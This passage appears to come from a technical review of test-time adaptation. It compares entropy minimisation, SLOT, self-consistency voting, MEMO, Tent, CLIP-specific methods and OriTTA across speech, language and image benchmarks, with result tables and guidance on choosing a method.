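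Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, derive a gradient that includes this effect. Let $\hat H(y)$ be the sum of the step entropies along a transcript $y$. Averaged over transcripts drawn from the model, it equals the entropy of the whole output. In the example, 0.998 with probability 0.6 and 1.366 with probability 0.4 average to 1.145. Differentiating this average gives two terms:

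$$\nabla_\theta H = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat H(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\hat H(y)\big]$$

The first term makes transcripts with high total entropy less likely. It has the form of a policy gradient, a tool from reinforcement learning, with entropy as the quantity to minimise. The second term lowers the entropy at each step of a given transcript, and it is the only one of the two that SGEM and similar methods use.

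A program can also estimate the entropy by $-\log\pi_\theta(y)$, the negative log-probability of a sampled transcript. The second term then vanishes because the probabilities of all transcripts always sum to one, so only the policy-gradient term remains. Both estimates are correct on average, but they may differ in noise.

Huang and colleagues tested these objectives on Whisper, OpenAI's autoregressive speech recogniser. For each utterance, they sampled 16 transcripts and adjusted the layer-normalisation parameters, repeating both steps ten times. They then transcribed the recording and reset the model. The table gives average word error rates for the base version of Whisper.

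| Method | Ten kinds of noise | Six foreign accents | Seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 22.5% | 19.4% | 24.6% |
| Per-token heuristic, greedy transcript | 21.9% | 18.8% | 24.1% |
| Full gradient, log-probability estimate | 21.3% | 17.7% | 24.2% |
| Full gradient, step-entropy estimate | 20.8% | 17.1% | 24.1% |
| Step-entropy version with beam search | 19.2% | 16.2% | 22.6% |

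The step-entropy version gains roughly three to four times as much as the heuristic on noisy and accented speech, but the two do not differ on other languages. The full gradient also needs several transcripts. With only one, it did worse than the heuristic because the policy-gradient term was too noisy.

The last row uses the 16 best transcripts from beam search instead of random ones, which biases the estimate but works best. However, a user could run beam search without adapting the model. For speech with Gaussian noise, beam search alone lowered the error rate from 27.4% to 24.7%, compared with 23.2% for the adapted model. In Polish, beam search alone reached 22.1%, better than the adapted model's 23.2%. Adaptation beat beam search in five of the six cases compared, but beam search alone achieved about 40% to 60% of the gain in those five. As with ZERO and TPT, much of the benefit comes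 from examining several candidates, which doesn't require gradients.

Adaptation also helps larger models, lowering the largest Whisper model's error rate from 8.5% to 7.6% on speech with Gaussian noise. Some corrections go beyond single words; for example, adaptation stopped the base model from repeating a number over and over.

### Speech models that follow instructions

In *SLM-TTA*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the per-token approach to Phi-4-Multimodal, a 5.6-billion-parameter model that accepts speech together with written instructions. On noisy LibriSpeech recordings, the word error rate fell from 5.8% to 5.0%. With echoes added, it fell by 6.4 points from 32.7%. They also tried cleaning up the recordings with a pretrained denoiser, the audio counterpart of purification, but this consistently worsened the results.

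The abstract describes adapting to the incoming utterance alone, but the experiments used batches of five recordings and reset the model after each batch. The results are therefore for a batch method, although the loss does not require more than one recording.

Memory is another obstacle for large models. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that existing speech methods mostly backpropagate through the layers that process the sound, which takes too much memory to scale easily.

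### SLOT: fitting a vector to the prompt

*SLOT* (2025) avoids most of this cost in language models by changing only the last stage of the computation. Before a language model predicts the next token, it has a vector of hidden features for each position in the text. A final matrix $W$ turns that vector into logits for the whole vocabulary. SLOT adds one adjustable vector $\delta$ to the features at every position:

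$$\text{logits} = W(h_t+\delta) = Wh_t + W\delta$$

The vector starts at zero. SLOT takes three gradient steps to make the model better at predicting the tokens of the prompt itself, given the tokens before them:

$$L(\delta) = -\sum_{t=2}^{n}\log p_\delta(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})$$

It then generates the answer with $\delta$ applied and resets $\delta$ to zero for the next prompt. The hidden features don't change during the three steps, so the program computes them once and reapplies only the final matrix. Even five steps added only 8% to the time for 30 questions.

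SLOT can learn from the prompt itself, which contains the correct next token at each position, whereas MEMO has to learn from the model's own predictions. Test-time training needed a model specially trained on an auxiliary task, such as predicting an image's rotation. SLOT works with an ordinary language model because it uses next-token prediction, which the model was already trained to do.

It is less clear why predicting the question better should improve the answer. The term $W\delta$ raises or lowers the scores of the same tokens at every position, regardless of the preceding text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, SLOT raised the scores of words such as "reasoning" and "think" and lowered those of digits. It lowered the score of the end-of-text token most, so the answers tended to become longer.

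SLOT raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K from 57.5% to 66.2%. The next table shows some results on harder tests: AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), Math500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

| Model | AIME24 | Math500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 13.3% → 20.0% | 57.6% → 58.8% | 25.8% → 32.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 26.7% → 26.7% | 77.0% → 78.0% | 54.0% → 55.1% |
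| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.0% → 80.0% | 96.8% → 96.2% | 65.7% → 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 63.3% → 73.3% | 95.8% → 96.0% | 65.7% → 68.7% |
| Average change, all 12 models | +6.4 points | +0.45 points | +2.9 points |

The average gains on AIME24 and Math500 each amount to about two questions, although the AIME24 gain is much larger as a percentage. In a separate test on AIME24 with the smallest DeepSeek model, accuracy varied between 23.3% and 33.3% as the number of steps went from one to five, with no steady trend, compared with 26.7% without SLOT. Another group's experiments in *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) gave the same AIME24 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but no gain on AMC, another set of competition problems.

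### Robustness or plain accuracy?

The benchmarks used to test SLOT don't have matching shifted and unshifted versions, so the scores measure accuracy but not whether SLOT reduces the damage from a shift. The argument for calling SLOT a robustness method is that some prompts contain instructions unlike anything in the training data. In the GSM8K test, the prompt specified that reasoning and answers go inside special tags, and Qwen2.5-7B often didn't follow this format. With SLOT, it followed the format more often and its accuracy improved.

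Part of the gain may therefore come from producing answers that the scoring program can read. In a GSM8K example from *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), a model correctly answered 91, but the program marked it wrong because another number came later in the sentence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) similarly attributes some very large gains from entropy minimisation to maths models that initially scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions.

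SLOT's improvements aren't limited to formatting. In one of its published examples, the unadapted model's response included a statement that it would calculate the price of a cup, but it gave $100 without any calculation. With SLOT, the model worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, $145. This shows better reasoning on an ordinary question, which isn't evidence of robustness. A direct test of robustness would be to ask the same questions in familiar and unfamiliar forms and measure whether SLOT narrows the performance gap between them.

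### Voting over sampled answers

A language model can also give several answers to the same prompt, because it chooses each token at random according to the probabilities. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduce self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. It passes all three membership tests. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also ran a small test of distribution shift, in which the prompt showed how to join the last letters of two words and the question required doing so for four. Self-consistency raised accuracy from 65.8% to 70.8%.

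Self-consistency uses a vote like ZERO's, but it keeps the input fixed and samples different reasoning paths from question to answer. Test-time augmentation has to alter the image because an image classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. Self-consistency can correct an occasional slip in the reasoning, but it may not help when the wording of the question misleads the model, because every sample starts from the same wording. Rewording the question might avoid the problem.

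Drawing more samples makes a majority vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. If the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. If the whole 60% goes to one wrong answer, a vote over three samples is right only 35% of the time, and a larger vote does even worse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes majorities that are wrong because the sample was too small to reveal the most common answer, which more samples can fix, from those that are wrong because the most common answer is itself wrong.

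Recent results suggest that the benefit of voting has shrunk. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) finds that on newer models the gains level off early and sometimes reverse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond with 64 samples per question. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. The average can rise despite this because voting can reduce an already small chance of being right to almost none on many questions, while raising it a great deal on a few others.

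*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On Math500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Matching errors are harder for a majority vote to correct, but reasoning also left fewer questions on which the model was mostly wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On Math500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in both modes.

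Giving confident answers more weight doesn't seem to help. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, and none beat an unweighted vote after correction for the number of tests. Entropy is a poor guide here partly because, as Bahuguna found, its average over a chain of about 600 tokens mostly measures how fluent the text is, since only one of those tokens is the answer. In a speech transcript, every word counts towards the score, so average entropy is more relevant.

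### Why test-time reinforcement learning does not qualify

*TTRL* (2025) also starts with a vote, but uses the result to train the model. It samples many answers to each unlabelled test question, rewards those that match the majority, and updates the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The updates accumulate over a set of questions, so the answer to one question depends on the others, and the method does not meet the criterion that nothing carries over from one input to the next. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes this kind of training as online optimisation on a stream of test data.

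The accumulation also makes a wrong majority more damaging than in self-consistency, where it affects only one question. In test-time reinforcement learning, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the votes in each round.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) adapts a language model to one unlabelled question for about ten steps, then tests the changed model on whole datasets. It is therefore not a single-input method, even though it trains on a single example. A single-input version would have to restore the original weights before the next question.

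## How single-input methods compare with special training, batches and streams

A method that works on ordinary models and one input at a time gets no help from special training or other test images. How much performance it loses as a result depends mostly on the kind of distribution shift. Other test images help a great deal on ImageNet-C but are useless or harmful on ImageNet-A.

### Special training

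Zhang and colleagues compared MEMO with rotation-based test-time training. The table gives error rates for small networks on the CIFAR test sets.

| Network and method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-26 | 9.2% | 18.4% | 22.5% |
| The same with test-time augmentation | 7.3% | 14.8% | 19.9% |
| The same with MEMO | 7.3% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-26 trained jointly on the rotation task | 8.1% | 16.7% | 22.8% |
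| The same with test-time training | 7.9% | 15.9% | 21.5% |

MEMO has the lower error on all three sets, but the two methods start from different networks. Joint training had already lowered the error on the uncorrupted sets before any adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, MEMO removes about 13% of its starting network's errors, and test-time training removes about 6% of its own starting network's errors. The figures for joint training and test-time training come from Sun and colleagues' paper, while Zhang and colleagues trained the ordinary networks themselves, so training details may account for part of the difference.

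Plain averaging over altered copies also beats test-time training on every set, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of altered copies than for MEMO's gradient step. It covers only one small network and one auxiliary task, and test-time training might perform better with a better task.

### Batches of test images

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compared single-input methods with methods that use many test images. The table shows their results for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for RVT\*-small, the transformer built for robustness. ImageNet-C values are mCE, and the others are error rates in percent.

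| Method | Test images used | ResNet-50: C | R | A | RVT\*-small: C | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Single-point normalisation | 1 | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Normalisation statistics from a batch | 256 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 99.8 | 44.3 | 51.0 | 78.3 |
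| Tent, reset after each batch | 64 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 99.7 | – | – | – |
| Tent, online | 64 and all earlier ones | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |

On ImageNet-C, methods that use many images improve the ResNet-50 far more than methods that use one. MEMO, which uses a single image, lowers the mCE by 6.8 points, while statistics from 256 images lower it by 15.1 and online Tent lowers it by 22.3. Online Tent's mCE is 10.3 points lower than that of the version that resets the model after each batch, so nearly half of its gain comes from carrying its changes over to later batches.

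Batches and streams lose most of their advantage on ImageNet-R. MEMO does better there than both methods that handle each batch separately, and online Tent leads it by only 1.1 points. A batch of renditions may contain embroidery, cartoons and sculptures, so its average statistics probably don't describe any of them well.

On ImageNet-A, the batch methods barely help the ResNet-50 and make the transformer worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that a batch from ImageNet-C provides a lot of information about the corruption its images share, whereas the photographs in ImageNet-A have nothing obvious in common except that they are difficult. Adapting the model to their average then disturbs it without correcting anything. The damage was larger for models that started with lower error. Using statistics from 256 images raised the error by 0.7 points for a network that started at 96.1%, by 2.0 for one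 that started at 91.9% and by 4.4 for the transformer, which started at 73.9%.

For the transformer, MEMO also has the best result on ImageNet-C. One possible reason is that Tent normally changes only the normalisation layers, while MEMO changes every weight. When Zhang and colleagues let Tent change every weight too, its mCE on ImageNet-C improved from 46.8 to 44.7, but its error on ImageNet-R rose from 50.7% to 74.1%. MEMO can change all the weights with less risk because it restores them after each image.

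These comparisons don't test the methods under equal conditions. MEMO has to classify each image as soon as it arrives, while the batch methods wait for 64 or 256 images, and online Tent also benefits from the images it has already processed. At one photo a minute, the first image in a batch of 256 would wait more than four hours for its label. Tests on ImageNet-C also usually evaluate each corruption separately, and Schneider and colleagues found that mixing corruptions removed almost all the benefit of batch statistics.

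*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), the paper that introduced SAR, tested online methods on streams of mixed corruptions. Tent collapsed on some of the models, leaving them less accurate than they were without adaptation. MEMO and Gao and colleagues' diffusion-based purifier did better than Tent but needed much more computation. Neither of these two methods carries changes from one image to the next, so mixed corruptions, unbalanced classes and a batch size of one don't affect them.

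### Adding single-input methods to robust training

A developer who controls the training can gain more by changing it than by using a single-input method. Training a ResNet-50 with two kinds of heavy augmentation, DeepAugment and AugMix, lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 53.6, slightly lower than the ordinary network reached with online Tent.

The two approaches also work together. MEMO lowered the robust network's mCE further, to 49.8, and its error on ImageNet-R from 53.2% to 49.2%. The 3.8-point reduction in mCE is smaller than the 6.8 points on the ordinary ResNet-50, probably because the augmented training had already corrected some of the same mistakes. However, MEMO doesn't always help robust models less, since its largest reduction in mCE, 8.8 points, was on RVT\*-small.

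### More than twenty methods for CLIP

In their study of CLIP, Huang and colleagues ran more than 20 methods in one codebase, a benchmark they call TTABC. They sort the methods into three groups by what changes at test time:

- Parameter-based methods take gradient steps on prompts, class vectors or normalisation layers.
- State-based methods leave the model alone and store information from earlier images.
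- Inference-based methods change neither, and refine the prediction using only what is currently available.

The table gives representative results for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder, with single-input methods in the first and third groups. Natural shifts are the four shifted versions of ImageNet, the ten specialised datasets cover subjects such as flowers and satellite images, and the ImageNet-C images are corrupted at the highest severity. BATCLIP adapts CLIP's image and text encoders together. DeYO builds on Tent and uses a shuffled copy of each image to help decide whether to learn from it.

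| Method | Group | Carries information over | Natural shifts | Specialised datasets | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | no | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% |
| TPT | parameter | no | 59.91% | 64.99% | 25.55% |
| TPS | parameter | no | 63.01% | 65.17% | 27.43% |
| ZERO | inference | no | 60.93% | 64.11% | 22.95% |
| MTA | inference | no | 60.77% | 64.86% | 25.42% |
| TDA | state | yes | 58.50% | 66.49% | 27.86% |
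| DoTA | state | yes | 62.53% | 65.90% | 25.81% |
| OnZeta | state | yes | 59.86% | 69.39% | 29.38% |
| BATCLIP | parameter | yes | 57.46% | 64.10% | 30.91% |
| DeYO | parameter | yes | 57.86% | 64.33% | 34.98% |

Methods that use earlier images have no clear advantage on the natural shifts. TPS has the highest score, but TTABC runs it with Sui and colleagues' richer class vectors, so much of its lead over TPT probably comes from better text. The single-input methods ZERO and MTA still beat TDA and OnZeta, which use earlier images.

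Memory matters more on the specialised datasets, where the five best methods are all state-based. CLIP may represent aerial views of a class such as "annual crop land" poorly. Crops of one image can't supply the missing information, but a stream of satellite images can, because similar images form groups. OnZeta reached 57.95% on the satellite images, compared with 42.04% for TPT and 37.20% for ZERO. This dataset accounts for about four-fifths of TDA's average lead over TPT, but only about a third of OnZeta's. OnZeta also uses seven sentences per class, which helped ZERO on these datasets too.

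On corruptions, the best methods adapt the normalisation layers over many images, as they do for ordinary classifiers. TPT's average is almost identical to CLIP's because TPT is slightly better on all 12 corruptions other than noise and much worse on the three types of noise. With Gaussian noise, CLIP classifies 13.3% of the images correctly, TPT 8.9% and ZERO 3.8%. One reason may be that enlarging a small crop also enlarges the noise in it.

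### More steps or more views

Huang and colleagues also measured how much a parameter-based method gains from more gradient steps. On ImageNet-A, going from one step to 20 raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, but the time to process the whole test set rose from 26 minutes to 6.7 hours. Using 20 steps raised TPS's accuracy by only 0.7 points.

Using more views with a single step added 7.5 points for TPS, far more than extra steps did. For TPT, more steps and more views helped about equally, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the views matter most is clear only for TPS.

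TTABC's version of TPT may also make extra steps look more useful than they are. It takes plain gradient steps, whereas the original uses AdamW. Shu and colleagues' original reached 54.8% on ImageNet-A with one step, about what TTABC's version reached after four. TTABC also adds AugMix to the views, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by 1.7 points for TPT and 3.5 for TPS. TTABC therefore probably understates the accuracy that single-input methods can reach on ImageNet-A.

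### What happens when updates accumulate

When Huang and colleagues ran TPT on ImageNet-A without its usual resets, its accuracy fell from 50.6% on the first 500 images to 10.8% on the fourth 500 and 3.3% on the last group.

They then tested whether the accumulation itself was the cause. For each image, they used the true label to keep only views that CLIP classified correctly, but still updated the prompt with TPT's ordinary entropy loss. Without any resets, accuracy stayed around 60% or higher to the end. It stayed almost as high when they replaced a fifth of the correct views with incorrect ones, but fell below 2% within 1,000 images when they replaced half. A model can therefore learn from a long stream if it classifies most of the views it learns from correctly, but there is no direct way to check this without labels.

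HisTPT, which combines prompt tuning with a memory of earlier images, avoided the collapse but gained little from those images. Its overall accuracy on ImageNet-A was 47.8%, about the same as CLIP's, while TPT with a reset after each image reached 52.1%.

### Streams with correlated labels

Real streams often show the same class many times in a row. A wildlife camera may photograph one herd of deer for an hour, so a picture of a deer is probably followed by another.

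To imitate this, Huang and colleagues divided the test stream into time slots and used a Dirichlet distribution to draw the share of each class's images that would fall in each slot. The distribution has a setting that controls how unequal the shares are, ranging from every class being spread evenly through the stream to all the images of one class arriving before any of the next.

The CLIP methods that use earlier images didn't collapse on these streams, but they didn't benefit either. Most stayed close to unadapted CLIP and did worse as the classes became more concentrated. Two methods designed for such streams, StatA and MOON, classify a batch of images jointly and estimate which classes are common in it. When the classes arrived one after another, they reached 53.5% and 71.0%. (MOON comes from some of the same researchers as TTABC.)

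A single-input method handles each picture independently, so a run of 50 deer pictures neither helps nor hurts its accuracy on the next one. This makes it a useful baseline for any method designed for correlated streams.

### OriTTA and online adaptation with one image at a time

Online adaptation doesn't require a batch. The best recent evidence comes from OriTTA, which Hwang and colleagues tested on streams that deliver one image at a time.

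OriTTA relies on the fact that a corruption changes an image's features but not the final layer that turns features into class scores. That layer therefore still indicates where the features of each class should lie. With $\mathbf w_c$ for the final layer's weights for class $c$ and $\bar{\mathbf w}$ for their average over all classes, OriTTA computes a direction and a target point for each class:

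$$\mathbf v_c = \frac{\mathbf w_c-\bar{\mathbf w}}{\lVert\mathbf w_c-\bar{\mathbf w}\rVert}, \qquad \boldsymbol\mu_c = \boldsymbol\omega + s\,\mathbf v_c$$

Moving in the direction $\mathbf v_c$ raises the score of class $c$ as quickly as possible relative to the average score. The starting point $\boldsymbol\omega$ is close to the average features of OriTTA's artificial images, and the class scores there are nearly equal. The distance $s$ is the typical distance of those images' features from $\boldsymbol\omega$. All of these are fixed before the first test image arrives.

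For each test image, OriTTA checks whether the features are close enough to the target direction for the predicted class. If so, it adjusts the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers to bring the features closer to that direction. Unlike Tent, it doesn't minimise the entropy of the model's predictions.

The table shows average accuracy for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. "Sorted" means the images of each class arrive together in one block. The last column is from a separate test with 100 random orders of the fog images and shows the share of runs in which accuracy fell below 5%.

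| Method | Reset at each corruption: shuffled | Sorted | No scheduled reset: shuffled | Sorted | Collapsed on fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 24.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 100% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 30.8% | 27.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 21.6% | 0% |
| DeYO | 42.9% | 43.2% | 12.5% | 12.4% | 66% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 46.3% | 13.9% | 10.9% | 33% |
| SaTeen | 45.2% | 44.9% | 10.8% | 11.8% | 62% |
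| OriTTA | 49.6% | 49.0% | 40.8% | 42.0% | 0% |

OriTTA leads in all four settings, and its lead is by far the largest when the model goes through all 15 corruptions without a scheduled reset. On fog, it averaged 59.0% over the 100 runs, which differed only in the order of the images. EATA and SAR also avoided collapse but averaged only 46.2% and 33.2%. The three other methods with the highest accuracy in the first column each collapsed in at least a third of the runs. With a vision transformer that uses layer normalisation, most of the other methods were fairly stable, and OriTTA's lead shrank to between 0.4 and 1.3 points.

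OriTTA's accuracy differed by less than a point between batch sizes of 1 and 64. Online adaptation can therefore benefit from many images seen over time, without needing them in the same batch.

This stability depends on OriTTA's memory of one image per class and its check for collapse. In the runs without scheduled resets, the check restored the original weights about five times per run. Hwang and colleagues added the check to SAR, whose own recovery rule had been restoring weights that were already damaged. SAR's accuracy on the sorted stream rose from 21.6% to 38.5%, and its resets fell from about 9,000 to three. Much of the difference between online methods may therefore come from how they recover rather than what they learn.

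The comparison with single-input methods is limited because Hwang and colleagues didn't run MEMO and tested only artificial corruptions, the kind of shift on which earlier images help most. OriTTA's results could be quite different on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A.

### Choosing a method

The results suggest using other test images if they share the same unfamiliar property and the system is allowed to learn from them, and using a single-input method otherwise.

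| Kind of shift | With one image | With many related images |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur or fog | Mixed normalisation statistics, or MEMO if there is time | Batch statistics, or online adaptation with a check for collapse |
| Drawings and other changes of style | MEMO, or TPS for CLIP | Online adaptation, for a small extra gain at most |
| Unrelated difficult photographs | MEMO or test-time augmentation, or ZERO for CLIP | No clear reason to use the other images |
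| Specialised classes that CLIP knows poorly | Better descriptions of the classes | A state-based method such as OnZeta |

The order in which images arrive can matter more than the comparisons in the table. If corruptions change from one image to the next, as on a website that receives photos from many people, batch statistics lose most of their value. If classes arrive in long blocks, an online method needs testing on sorted data as well as shuffled data. EATA's accuracy in the table above fell from 27.3% on shuffled images to 7.6% when the order changed.

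Privacy requirements may rule out any method that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. OriTTA stores test images, so one patient's scan could stay in memory and influence another patient's result. Methods that keep only features or changed weights still let earlier inputs affect later answers. To explain or reproduce one result from any of these methods, a hospital would need the system's state when it produced that result. With a single-input method, it needs only the original model, the scan, the settings and any random seed.

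The choice among single-input methods depends mostly on the time budget. On Zhang and colleagues' machine, MEMO with 64 views took about 39 times as long as single-point normalisation, and with four views about four times as long. OriTTA took 5.4 hours for 750,000 images, about four times the 1.3 hours that classification took without adaptation. For CLIP, Huang and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per image for TPT and 21 seconds for DiffTPT, which has to generate new images. Most state-based and inference-based methods took between 0.10 and 0.15 seconds. ZERO is therefore a sensible first choice for natural photographs, but its results on noise and satellite images are a good reason to compare it with unadapted CLIP on a few hundred labelled examples first.
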